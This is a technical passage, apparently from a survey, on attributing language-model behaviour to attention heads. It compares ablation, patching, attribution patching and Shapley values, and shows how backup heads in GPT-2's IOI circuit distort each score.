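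Later work is more mixed. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing five heads of Llama 3.1 8B lowered its score on school mathematics problems by 40.6 points with zero ablation and 36.3 with mean ablation, a difference within the spread between samples. Li and Subramani repeated their experiments with mean ablation and reached the same conclusions. But *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) found that the practical versions of mean ablation often barely distinguished one group of heads from another. Zero ablation removes both a head's average output and its variation from prompt to prompt, while mean ablation removes only the variation. Both methods can therefore show a large effect for a group of heads but give different results for the many heads with small effects, which usually include the backups.

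Optimal ablation has two drawbacks in a network with backups. First, the constant that does the least damage may be the one that best activates a backup, which makes the primary head look even less important. Li and Janson acknowledge that their method may activate unused mechanisms, but they doubt that models have many on complex tasks, because redundancy wastes capacity. The IOI backups show that the problem occurs on at least one simple task. Second, the best constant depends on which other heads are missing, so a full game would require a separate optimization for every coalition.

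### Recomputing or freezing later heads

After an ablation, researchers usually let later heads recompute their outputs from the changed input, but they can instead freeze those heads at their outputs from the intact model. Suppose P is a primary head and B is its dormant backup.

| Heads working | none | P | B | P, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B recomputed | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B frozen | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

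With recomputing, P and B are interchangeable, so any method that satisfies the symmetry axiom must give them the same score. With freezing, B is a null player and P adds 1 to every coalition it joins, so any method that gives null players nothing and shares out the whole payoff must give P everything. The same axioms can produce both results because the experiments differ.

The three-head game shows that it also matters which heads the researcher freezes.

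| Heads working | none | U | P | B | U, P | U, B | P, B | U, P, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All recomputed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Only B frozen | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| P and B frozen | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If only B is frozen, U and P are both necessary and have equal roles. Freezing P as well makes U a null player, because U affects the answer only through P and B, and neither responds to it any longer. It would be strange to call U a null player when the model needs that head.

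Denoising a single head is similar to the case in the last row. The researcher inserts P's output from a clean run, in which U was working, so P appears to restore the answer on its own. If P had to compute its output without U, it would restore nothing.

Measurements on GPT-2 small show how much the payoffs of these games can differ for the same coalition, "every head except the name-movers". Gong and colleagues measured a logit difference of 2.29 when they removed the name-movers and recomputed everything else, which raised the backups' direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. Freezing the eight backups at their intact outputs lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, to about 1.7. Subtracting the name-movers' direct contribution from the intact model's score, without letting any later component respond, would leave almost nothing.

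*Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) describes one intermediate option, an ablation that keeps every head's attention weights from the intact run but recomputes the information that the heads copy. The results were similar to those of a full ablation. They would probably differ on the IOI task, because the backups respond to the loss of the name-movers largely by attending more to "Mary", and fixed weights would prevent that.

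### The dual game

The payoff function v records the performance that survives when only S is working. A researcher can instead record the damage from removing S. This gives the dual game,

v*(S) = v(N) − v(N∖S),

where N∖S is the set of players outside S. *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2022) describes v* as the shortfall in value due to a coalition. In the two toy games, with recomputing, the damage is as follows.

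| Heads removed | none | P | B | P, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage, two-head game | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

| Heads removed | none | U | P | B | U, P | U, B | P, B | U, P, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage, three-head game | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two-head game has changed from OR to AND. Either head is enough to keep the behaviour, so a researcher has to remove both to stop it. The three-head game changes from "U and (P or B)" to "U or (P and B)", because a researcher can stop the behaviour by removing either U or both P and B. AND and OR swap in this way in every game whose payoffs are all 0 or 1. In such games, a coalition wins in the dual exactly when the players outside it lose in the original (*The topology of simple games*, 2025).

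Duality also swaps the two simplest scores. Since v(∅) = 0, a head's add-one-in effect in the dual is

v*({i}) − v*(∅) = v(N) − v(N∖{i}),

which is its leave-one-out effect in the original. Its leave-one-out effect in the dual is

v*(N) − v*(N∖{i}) = v(N) − [v(N) − v({i})] = v({i}),

its add-one-in effect in the original. In the two-head game P has a leave-one-out effect of 0 and an add-one-in effect of 1, and in the dual these are reversed. A statement that a head "contributes nothing on its own" is therefore incomplete until it is clear whether the payoff is surviving performance or damage.

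The frozen version of the two-head game is its own dual. P alone preserves the behaviour, and removing P alone destroys it. Without redundancy, scoring a set of heads by the behaviour it preserves on its own gives the same result as scoring it by the behaviour lost when it is removed.

### Coalitions the model never meets

With all 144 heads of GPT-2 small as players, there are 2<sup>144</sup> coalitions, or about 2 × 10<sup>43</sup>. A typical coalition is missing about half the heads, a state that no text produces and that the model was not trained to handle. One can reasonably object that the payoffs of these coalitions measure how the model malfunctions, and that averaging over them reveals little about how it works. Huang raises a version of this objection even to zero ablation of single heads.

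Choosing a more natural replacement value helps only up to a point. A model's components almost fully determine one another, so nearly any change to one of them produces a combination that no input would produce, as explained in the appendix to *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. Ruling out all such combinations would rule out removing even one head. Li and Janson propose a narrower test of whether the replacement misleads later components. An unfamiliar value does no harm if those components process it as they would a familiar one.

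Training a model with dropout would expose it to states with missing heads, so measurements of its coalitions would be more trustworthy. But Li and Janson expect such a model to be more redundant as well, which would mean more backups.

The main reply to the objection is that a claim about removal is a claim about these states. The claim that the model would still answer "Mary" without head 9.9 describes a model without that head, so no natural text can test it. There is also evidence that the responses are more than general malfunction. Gong and colleagues ranked the remaining heads by how much their ablation effects grew once the name-movers were removed. The ranking separated the known backups from other heads with a score of 0.94, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The score fell to 0.40 when they instead removed other sets of three heads, chosen from 5,000 random sets to match the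 name-movers in depth and in the damage caused by removing them.

The reply justifies only the coalitions that a claim is about. To show that P and B back each other up, a researcher needs four coalitions, and the claim is about all four. A score that averages over coalitions with seventy heads missing needs a further argument, especially if it is meant to describe the intact model.

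## Removing or restoring one head at a time

Most attribution experiments measure only one marginal contribution for each head, either its leave-one-out effect (LOO) or its add-one-in effect (AOI):

LOO<sub>i</sub> = v(N) − v(N∖{i})

AOI<sub>i</sub> = v({i}) − v(∅)

Noising a single head measures its leave-one-out effect, since every other head still runs on the clean prompt. Zero and mean ablation measure the same effect but use different replacement values. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) reports a rank correlation of exactly 1 between leave-one-out scores and single-head mean ablation, and notes that this is an algebraic identity.

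Denoising a single head measures an add-one-in effect, since only that head has its clean output. However, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out, that output comes from a run in which all earlier components were working. Denoising therefore measures the effect in a game where any head that is present keeps its output from the clean run.

Both scores take little compute. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), a survey of methods that explain a model by withholding parts of its input, notes that these scores need only one extra coalition per player. For GPT-2 small, that means 144 patched runs per prompt, compared with 2<sup>144</sup> coalitions for the full game.

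In the two toy games, with heads recomputing their outputs, the scores are as follows.

| Game | Payoff to share | Leave-one-out | Add-one-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-head (P, B) | 1 | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Three-head (U, P, B) | 1 | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

In the three-head game, U is the only head that the model can't do without, and no head achieves anything alone.

Actual denoising gives different results if B is a dormant backup. B's output in the clean run contains almost nothing, because P was working, so restoring it doesn't help. Restoring P's clean output does help, because it contains the answer. Denoising therefore gives (1, 0) in the two-head game and (0, 1, 0) in the three-head game, which are the add-one-in effects when P and B are frozen at their intact outputs.

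### Which axioms the two scores satisfy

Neither score always adds up to the total payoff. In the two-head game the total payoff is 1, but the leave-one-out effects add up to 0 and the add-one-in effects to 2. In the three-head game the leave-one-out effects add up to 1, but only by coincidence. P and B get no credit, even though removing them together would also destroy the whole payoff.

Both scores satisfy three other common axioms:

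- **Null players get zero.** A null player changes no coalition's payoff, so both its leave-one-out effect and its add-one-in effect are zero.
- **Interchangeable heads get equal scores.** Suppose v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every coalition S that contains neither i nor j. If S is everyone else, this gives v(N∖{j}) = v(N∖{i}), so the leave-one-out effects are equal. If S is empty, it gives equal add-one-in effects.
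- **Scores are additive.** If one payoff function is the sum of two others, each head's score is the sum of its scores in the two games, because each score is just one payoff minus another.

Additivity lets a researcher average a head's scores over prompts and get its score for the average payoff. This no longer works if the researcher takes absolute values first, as some rankings do. A head that adds 1 to the payoff on one prompt and subtracts 1 on another has an average effect of 0 but an average absolute effect of 1.

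Game theorists call a rule with these three properties a semivalue. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (2024) cites a theorem from 1981 that describes every such rule. With n players, a semivalue has the form

φ<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>k</sub> α<sub>k</sub> Σ<sub>|S|=k−1</sub> [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where S ranges over coalitions without i, and the weights, counted once for every coalition, add up to 1. The leave-one-out effect puts all the weight on the largest coalition (α<sub>n</sub> = 1), and the add-one-in effect puts it all on the empty one (α<sub>1</sub> = 1).

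If someone only wants to rank the heads, it may not matter that the scores don't add up to the total. *Data Banzhaf* (2022) makes this argument about scoring training examples, where a common aim is to find the bad ones, and it would also apply to a search for the most important heads. But redundancy also distorts the ranking. In the two-head game, leave-one-out gives P the same score as a head unrelated to the task. The null player axiom doesn't prevent this, because it requires null players to get zero but allows other players to get zero too. In the three-head game, leave-one-out gives zero to P and B, and add-one-in gives zero to all three heads, although none of them is a null player.

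Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, describe the same failure for two representations that do an identical job when only one is needed. They also give a proof that leave-one-out effects can't be Shapley values except in a degenerate case. A head's Shapley value is the average of its marginal contributions over all the orders in which the heads could join. In their proof, they overlook games in which the heads don't interact. If one head always adds 2 and another always adds 1, leave-one-out, add-one-in and the Shapley value all give (2, 1). The rules can disagree only when a head's contribution depends on which other heads are working.

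### Noising equals denoising plus an interaction

Vaidyanathan and colleagues show how much this dependence contributes to an ordinary patching result. Each head requires four runs, two of them patched. Y is the logit difference in each run.

| | Everything else from the corrupted prompt | Everything else from the clean prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Head from the corrupted prompt | Y<sub>00</sub> | Y<sub>01</sub> |
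| Head from the clean prompt | Y<sub>10</sub> | Y<sub>11</sub> |

Denoising measures Y<sub>10</sub> − Y<sub>00</sub> and noising measures Y<sub>11</sub> − Y<sub>01</sub>. Subtracting one from the other gives

noising effect = denoising effect + INT,

INT = Y<sub>11</sub> − Y<sub>10</sub> − Y<sub>01</sub> + Y<sub>00</sub>.

The four runs are the coalitions of a game with two players, the head and everything else. The interaction term INT is how much the head's contribution changes when everything else switches from the corrupted prompt to the clean one. For name-mover 9.9, INT is −2.28, which cancels nearly nine tenths of the contribution the head makes when everything else runs on the corrupted prompt.

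In the two-head game, INT is −1 for each head, since each adds 1 without the other and 0 with it. In the three-head game, INT is +1 for U. It is 0 for P, because P's dependence on U and its redundancy with B cancel. A head can therefore have zero interaction with the rest of the model as a whole and still interact strongly with particular heads.

The interaction is hard to avoid in a transformer because later layers apply nonlinear functions to the residual stream, which is a sum of earlier outputs. Patching a head changes one term of that sum, and the effect depends on the other terms, which bypass the head and carry information from the unpatched prompt.

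Vaidyanathan and colleagues make this precise. Let δ<sub>M</sub> be the difference between the head's clean and corrupted outputs, δ<sub>B</sub> the corresponding difference in the rest of the stream at that point, and Ψ the function that turns the stream into the final score. Then

INT = δ<sub>M</sub><sup>T</sup> H̄ δ<sub>B</sub>,

|INT| ≤ ‖δ<sub>M</sub>‖ ‖δ<sub>B</sub>‖ max ‖∇²Ψ‖,

where ∇²Ψ is the matrix of second derivatives of Ψ, which measures its curvature, and H̄ is the average of that matrix over the region between the four runs. The interaction vanishes if the head's output is the same on both prompts, if the rest of the stream is, or if the later layers act linearly in that region.

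In a smooth version of the two-head game, P and B each write 1 to a stream that holds a single number z, and the score is Ψ(z) = 1.5z − 0.5z². The score is 0 with neither head and 1 with one or both. The second derivative is −1 everywhere, so the formula gives INT = 1 × (−1) × 1 = −1, as before.

Since the bound depends on how far the two prompts move the model, similar prompts should produce small interactions. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested this by ranking all the heads by noising and again by denoising. The table gives the rank correlation between the two lists, where 1 means the same order.

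| Task | Model | Difference between the prompts | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | GPT-2 small | One word, singular or plural | 0.996 |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | The two names swapped | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | One pronoun | 0.603 |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | Three unrelated names | 0.509 |
| IOI | GPT-2 medium | Three unrelated names | 0.15 |

A researcher could make the two tests agree by always choosing similar prompts, but this may hide the mechanism under study, as the name swap hid the induction heads.

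An attribution method could also do perfectly on a benchmark and still fail on a trained model. Some researchers test methods on transformers compiled from short programs with a tool called Tracr, because the right answer is then known. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found essentially no interaction for any component or input pair in 99 of 129 such programs. Tracr stores each variable in its own part of the stream, so the effects of changing one component and changing the rest usually add up.

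### What each test hides in the IOI circuit

The IOI results, from the 1,000 prompt pairs with three unrelated names, show which kinds of head each test misses. The brackets give each head's rank among all 144.

| Head | Role | Denoising | Noising | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name-mover | 2.58 (1) | 0.29 (12) | −2.28 |
| 9.6 | Name-mover | 1.09 (2) | −0.47 (142) | −1.56 |
| 10.10 | Backup | 0.48 (4) | 0.11 (20) | −0.37 |
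| 9.0 | Backup | 0.08 (12) | −0.02 (128) | −0.10 |
| 10.2 | Backup | 0.13 (11) | 0.05 (29) | −0.07 |
| 11.2 | Backup | −0.36 (142) | −0.36 (141) | 0.00 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.02 (133) | 1.21 (1) | 1.24 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.02 (19) | 1.08 (2) | 1.06 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate-token | 0.00 (63) | 0.54 (5) | 0.54 |
| 10.7 | Negative name-mover | −1.61 (144) | −1.25 (144) | 0.37 |

Noising understates the importance of the heads that write the answer. Head 9.6 has the second-largest denoising effect, yet noising ranks it third from last because ablating it raises the logit difference by 0.47. The four backups that behave like name-movers fall from ranks 4–12 under denoising to ranks 15–128 under noising. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* lists name-movers 9.9 and 10.0 and previous-token head 4.11 as showing almost no effect under single-head mean ablation. Vaidyanathan and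 colleagues rank the same three heads 12th, 10th and 7th under noising, so the extent of the problem depends on the experiment.

Denoising instead misses the heads that supply information to other heads. All nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads rank in the top 26 under noising, but only one of them, head 5.5, does under denoising. Restoring S-inhibition head 8.6, for example, gives the name-movers the clean signal for which name to avoid, but the corrupted prompt contains neither "Mary" nor "John", so they have no right answer to copy. The heads that supply information correspond to U in the three-head game.

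Using both tests would recover U and P but can still miss a dormant backup. Heads 11.2 and 10.2 become more useful once the name-movers are gone, yet their INTs are only 0.00 and −0.07. Denoising doesn't expose this capacity because it restores the output that the head produced while the name-movers were working. Removing the name-movers, keeping the S-inhibition heads, and then ablating the backup does expose it. In the three-head game, this measures B's marginal contribution to {U}, a coalition that neither test uses.

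A negative INT is not reliable evidence of a backup either. Heads 10.10, 10.1 and 9.0 all have one, but their effects barely change when the name-movers are ablated. Something else in the clean run must make them less useful. These values are also averages over prompts, and may be far from the effect on a given sentence. For 22 of the 26 circuit heads, the standard deviation of the denoising effect across prompts is larger than its mean.

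### Gradient estimates of single-head effects

Even one patched run per component is too expensive when the components are small. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in a 70-billion-parameter model reading a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Attribution patching avoids the separate runs by using the gradient of the score. If a is the component's clean output and a′ its corrupted one, the estimated change in the score Y is

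(a′ − a)<sup>T</sup> ∂Y/∂a,

with the gradient taken in the clean run. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the estimate for every component at once.

Attribution patching estimates the leave-one-out effect, so it has the same problem with backups, and it adds errors of its own. In the smooth two-head game, the slope of Ψ at z = 2 is −0.5. Removing P changes z by −1, so attribution patching predicts that the score will rise by 0.5, but the true change is 0.

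Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, correct the estimate by adding the next term of the Taylor expansion, ½ δ<sup>T</sup>Hδ, where δ = a′ − a and H contains the second derivatives of the score. For P this term is ½ × (−1) × (−1)² = −0.5, which brings the estimate to exactly 0. The corrected estimate is right, but it makes P look irrelevant. Removing both heads lowers the score by 1, and all of that loss comes from a cross term, δ<sub>P</sub>Hδ<sub>B</sub> = −1, which single-component scores leave out. Zhang and Wang note that cross terms don't affect the ranking of single components, and that the computation needed for all of them would grow with the square of the number of components.

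The correction helps unevenly on real models. The errors below are averages over the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | With correction | With correction in five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia 410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
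| Llama 3.1 8B, factual recall | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |

The errors can change which heads a researcher includes in a circuit. Attribution patching underestimated the effect of head 4.11 in GPT-2 small by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th, while exact patching ranked it 7th. The correction raised it to 12th. GIM, which estimates what happens when several attention scores change together, did worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks by this single-component measure.

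A later method measures a few components exactly and uses the errors in their estimates to adjust the remaining estimates. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) reduced the error on single prompts by up to 26% compared with using the same computing time only to measure the components with the largest estimates exactly. They warn that accurate values for single-component effects don't guarantee an accurate prediction of the effect of changing a circuit's components together.

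Attribution patching fails completely with some metrics. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), which applies the estimate to connections between components, gives the example of KL divergence from the intact model's predictions. This divergence is at its minimum in the intact model, so its gradient there is zero and every component scores zero.

### AtP* and GradDrop

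Kramár and colleagues identified two reasons why attribution patching misses components that matter, and their method, AtP*, corrects for both. One is saturation, where a head already puts nearly all its attention on one word. A tiny change in the head's inputs then hardly changes its attention weights, although a full patch might change them completely. AtP* recalculates the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the model.

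The other is cancellation, which is closely related to self-repair. Suppose ablating a head has a direct effect of 1.0 and a later layer offsets 0.9 of it, so the total effect is 0.1. If the gradient overestimates the offset by 10%, the estimated total effect falls to 0.01, a tenth of the true value. In Pythia 12B, two of the three largest misses of this kind were neurons whose direct effects were about 5 and 12 times their total effects.

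The correction for cancellation, GradDrop, works as follows:

1. Block the gradient through one layer and compute the estimates for all components.
2. Repeat this for each of the model's L layers.
3. Average the absolute values of the L estimates for each component and multiply by L/(L − 1), to make up for the run that blocked the component's own layer.

Blocking a layer affects the estimate in the same way as holding that layer's output fixed, so one of the L estimates leaves out the backup's response. Kramár and colleagues use single-component patching as the true answer, but acknowledge that it gives less weight to components whose loss the model compensates for. They suggest that GradDrop partly offsets this.

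The offset is likely to be small. In the example above, with 12 layers and accurate gradients, blocking the backup's layer gives 1.0, blocking the head's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten gives 0.1. The final score is (1.0 + 0 + 10 × 0.1)/11, or about 0.18, which is closer to the leave-one-out effect of 0.1 than to the direct effect of 1.0. Kramár and colleagues also recommend checking the highest-ranked components with exact patching, but a fully backed-up head would score zero on that check and be removed from the list.

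Attribution patching can also give a primary head full credit by accident. If the backup responds only when much of the primary head's output is lost, a gradient taken in the intact model does not include that response, and the estimate is close to the primary head's direct effect. If the backup responds in proportion to the loss, as Ahmad and colleagues found for most of the components they tested, the gradient includes the response and the estimate is small.

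### Heads that matter only together

Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, compared gradients with ablations in small transformers trained from scratch to reverse or sort lists of integers. Each model had four layers, each with four heads and one MLP. Ye ranked components by the size of the gradient with respect to their weights, which is a common guide to which parts of a network can be deleted but is not attribution patching. Ye also ranked them by how much accuracy fell when each was mean-ablated alone. The average rank correlation between the two rankings was 0.72 for reversal and 0.27 for sorting.

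Ye calls components with a high gradient rank and a low ablation rank "gradient bloats". In the sorting models, they were mostly heads in the second layer. Ablating them one at a time lowered accuracy by an average of 3.1 percentage points, while ablating them together lowered it by 43.8 points. Ye describes the combined drop as 14 times what the single ablations predict.

That ratio compares the joint damage with the average damage from one component. If the components were independent, the joint damage would equal the sum of the single effects. Ye found an average of 3.5 such heads per sorting model, so if the joint ablation removed all of them, the single effects would add up to about 11 points and the ratio would be about four. The results varied widely between training runs. In one model, single ablations slightly improved accuracy on average, but joint ablation reduced it from 73% to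 zero, much as in the two-head game. In another, single ablations reduced accuracy by 9 points on average and joint ablation reduced it by only 14, which suggests no hidden redundancy.

These results also cast doubt on the word "bloat". Ye concludes that gradients overvalue these heads, but bases that judgement on single ablation, and the joint ablation shows that the heads are essential as a group. In this case the gradient ranking reflected importance that single ablation missed.

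The tasks are small and algorithmic, and Ye leaves pretrained language models to future work. Ye also scored the model by the share of lists it got entirely right, which can make independent heads look redundant. The closest comparison in GPT-2 small is Gong and colleagues' ratio of 1.9 for the name-movers and their backups.

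## The Shapley value and its four axioms

Leave-one-out and add-one-in effects each compare a head with a single coalition. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in the early 1950s, averages a head's marginal contributions over all coalitions. Imagine ablating every head and then restoring the heads one at a time in some order. Each head contributes the change in payoff at the moment it joins, and its Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders:

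φ<sub>i</sub> = (1/n!) Σ<sub>R</sub> [v(S<sub>i</sub>(R) ∪ {i}) − v(S<sub>i</sub>(R))],

where n is the number of heads, R ranges over the n! orders, and S<sub>i</sub>(R) is the set of heads restored before head i. In the two-head game there are two orders.

| Order | P adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| P, B | 1 | 0 |
| B, P | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 |

In the three-head game there are six.

| Order | U adds | P adds | B adds |
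|---|---|---|---|
| U, P, B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| U, B, P | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| P, U, B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| P, B, U | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B, U, P | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B, P, U | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

P gets credit only if it is added after U and before B, which happens in one of the six orders. U gets credit unless it is added first.

Many orders put the same heads before head i. If a coalition S has s heads, they can come before i in s! orders and the remaining heads can follow in (n − s − 1)! orders, so the formula can also run over coalitions:

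φ<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>S⊆N∖{i}</sub> [s!(n − s − 1)!/n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

The weights of all coalitions of a given size add up to 1/n. With 144 heads, the leave-one-out effect and the add-one-in effect each get a weight of 1/144 in a head's score.

### The four axioms

- **Efficiency.** The scores add up to the whole payoff: Σ<sub>i</sub> φ<sub>i</sub>(v) = v(N).
- **Symmetry.** If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every coalition S that contains neither head, then φ<sub>i</sub>(v) = φ<sub>j</sub>(v).
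- **Null player.** If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every coalition S without i, then φ<sub>i</sub>(v) = 0.
- **Additivity.** For any two payoff functions, φ<sub>i</sub>(v + w) = φ<sub>i</sub>(v) + φ<sub>i</sub>(w).

Leave-one-out and add-one-in effects satisfy the last three. The Shapley value also satisfies efficiency. In any single order, each head starts from the payoff the previous one reached, so the changes add up to v(N). Shapley proved that no other rule satisfies all four.

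The proof uses unanimity games. In the unanimity game u<sub>T</sub>, the payoff is 1 if every head in the set T is working, and 0 otherwise. Heads outside T are null players, so they get 0. Heads in T are interchangeable, so they get equal scores, and efficiency requires those scores to add up to 1. Each head in T therefore gets 1/|T|, or c/|T| if the payoff is c instead of 1.

Any game is a sum of unanimity games with suitable coefficients:

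v = Σ<sub>T</sub> d<sub>T</sub>u<sub>T</sub>, where d<sub>T</sub> = Σ<sub>S⊆T</sub> (−1)<sup>|T|−|S|</sup> v(S).

Game theorists call d<sub>T</sub> the Harsanyi dividend of T. It is the part of T's payoff that T's smaller subsets do not already account for. Additivity then leaves only one possible score for each head:

φ<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>T∋i</sub> d<sub>T</sub>/|T|.

In the two-head game, P and B each have a dividend of 1. The pair has a dividend of −1, because the second head adds nothing to the first. The heads in a set share its dividend equally, so P's score is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. In the three-head game, {U, P} and {U, B} each have a dividend of 1, and the full set has a dividend of −1. U gets 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3, and P gets 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. In both games, the redundancy appears as a negative dividend.

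### Young's axiom

Additivity is convenient, but it is harder to defend as a condition of fairness than the other three axioms. In 1985 the economist H. Peyton Young showed that a single condition, monotonicity, can replace both additivity and the null player axiom. Monotonicity requires φ<sub>i</sub>(v) ≥ φ<sub>i</sub>(w) whenever every marginal contribution of head i is at least as large in game v as in game w. A head with identical marginal contributions in two games must therefore get the same score in both.

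Three payoff functions are enough to show how this determines the scores in the two-head game.

| Heads working | none | P | B | P, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-head game | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Game w | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Game x | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

In game x the heads are interchangeable and share −1, so each gets −1/2. B has the same marginal contributions in w as in x (0 without P, −1 with it), so B also gets −1/2 in w. The scores in w must add up to 0, which leaves 1/2 for P. P has the same marginal contributions in the two-head game as in w (1 without B, 0 with it), so it gets 1/2 there too. The general proof removes one unanimity game at a time in the same way.

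Machine learning papers often state this form of the theorem with different names for the properties. Held and Yang (2022), in *Shapley Head Pruning*, list them as local accuracy (efficiency), missingness and consistency (Young's monotonicity).

Young's version shows that a head's score depends only on its own marginal contributions, so what the head does in the intact model matters only if it affects them. Suppose P alone gives a payoff of 1, B alone gives b, and both together give 1. Then P gets 1 − b/2 and B gets b/2. If further training improves the backup from b = 0 to b = 1, P's score falls from 1 to 1/2, even though P itself may not have changed.

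### How the axioms treat redundant heads

Efficiency requires P and B to share a payoff of 1, although the model doesn't need either one while it has the other. A similar situation arises in vision-language models when an image conflicts with what the model has learned. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) reports that 21 heads in Qwen-VL 7B promote the answer that fits the model's prior knowledge. In 85.5% of the examples where ablating all 21 changed the answer, no single ablation did. If the payoff is 1 when the model keeps its answer and 0 when it changes, the leave-one-out effects on these examples are all zero, while the Shapley values add up to 1.

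That doesn't make the 21 heads backups for one another. Ablating a single head still lowered the answer's logit margin by 0.2 to 1.7 points, so much of the apparent redundancy comes from scoring the answer as either changed or unchanged. The apparent redundancy also varies between models. In PaliGemma 3B, the figure was 35.3%, and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect.

The amount the heads share depends on which of them are players. If P is a player but B is left running throughout, restoring P changes nothing. The total payoff is then 0, and P gets 0 instead of 1/2. Efficiency guarantees that the scores add up to the effect of the chosen players, which may be much smaller than the effect of the mechanism a researcher is studying.

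B adds 1 when P is absent, so it is not a null player and gets credit. Real heads are rarely null players. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* gives the lowest and highest marginal contributions of 26 heads on the IOI task, measured in logit difference.

| Head | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Name-mover 9.9 | −0.57 | 2.04 |
| Backup 9.0 | −0.08 | 0.03 |
| Backup 10.1 | −0.22 | 0.11 |
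| Backup 10.6 | −0.17 | 0.51 |
| Backup 11.2 | −0.54 | 0.41 |
| Head 11.3 | −0.10 | 0.02 |

With 67 million possible coalitions, these ranges must come from a sample, and the true ones may be wider. None of the heads is a null player, not even 11.3, which Wang and colleagues left out of the circuit. Its range is as wide as that of backup 9.0, so a researcher can't use the axiom to separate weak backups from irrelevant heads. A Shapley value is an average of marginal contributions and must lie between the lowest and the highest, so 11.3 and 9.0 probably both score close to zero.

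Since additivity allows averaging over prompts, separate groups can share the work of scoring. *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) gives the example of several hospitals that test the same model but can't share patient data. Each can compute scores on its own data and share only the scores. But averaging can combine prompts on which different heads act as backups. Two models with heads P, B and C illustrate this.

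| | First half of prompts | Second half of prompts | Average scores (P, B, C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 needs | P or B | P or C | (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) |
| Model 2 needs | P | B or C | (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) |

In model 1, P has a backup on every prompt, so removing it does no damage. In model 2, P never has a backup, and removing it causes failure on half the prompts. P's average score is the same in both models, so the average hides this difference. A researcher can preserve it by keeping the scores for each prompt, which additivity makes easy because the researcher can always average them later.

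Symmetry gives P and B equal scores when later heads recompute their own outputs, although only P writes the answer in the intact model. This is reasonable if a researcher wants the score to describe the model's response to damage, but not if they want it to describe the intact model.

### Estimating Shapley values from random orders

An exact calculation for all the heads of GPT-2 small is impossible, so researchers usually estimate the scores by permutation sampling:

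1. Put the heads in a random order.
2. Ablate all of them, then restore them one at a time in that order.
3. Record the change in payoff as each head returns.
4. Repeat with new orders, and average the changes for each head.

One order takes about n payoff measurements and gives a marginal contribution for every head. The marginal contributions within each order add up to v(N), so the estimates also add up to v(N) after any number of orders.

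After m sampled orders, the standard error of a head's estimated score is σ/√m, where σ is the standard deviation of the head's marginal contributions across orders. For P in the two-head game, σ is 0.5, so 1,000 orders give an error of about 0.016, and halving that error takes 4,000. Small scores need more orders for the same relative precision, so backup heads with small scores are among the hardest to measure. If a head adds 1 in a fraction p of the orders and nothing in the rest, reducing the standard error to 10% of the score takes 100(1 − p)/p orders. That is 100 orders for a score of 1/2, 500 for 1/6 and 9,900 for 1/100.

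Some studies use a bound on the error to decide when to stop. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error is no more than

σ√(2 ln(3/δ)/m) + 3R ln(3/δ)/m,

where σ is now the standard deviation observed in the sample and R is the range of possible marginal contributions. For σ = 0.5, R = 1, δ = 0.1 and 1,000 orders, the bound is 0.05, about three times the standard error.

For 144 heads, 1,000 orders require about 144,000 payoff measurements, compared with 144 for leave-one-out. Each measurement averages over many prompts. Held and Yang scored the 144 heads of XLM-R, a multilingual language model, using 512 examples per measurement. Even with two shortcuts, the scoring took several days on one GPU and about 3.3 × 10<sup>16</sup> arithmetic operations, roughly 100 times as many as a gradient method.

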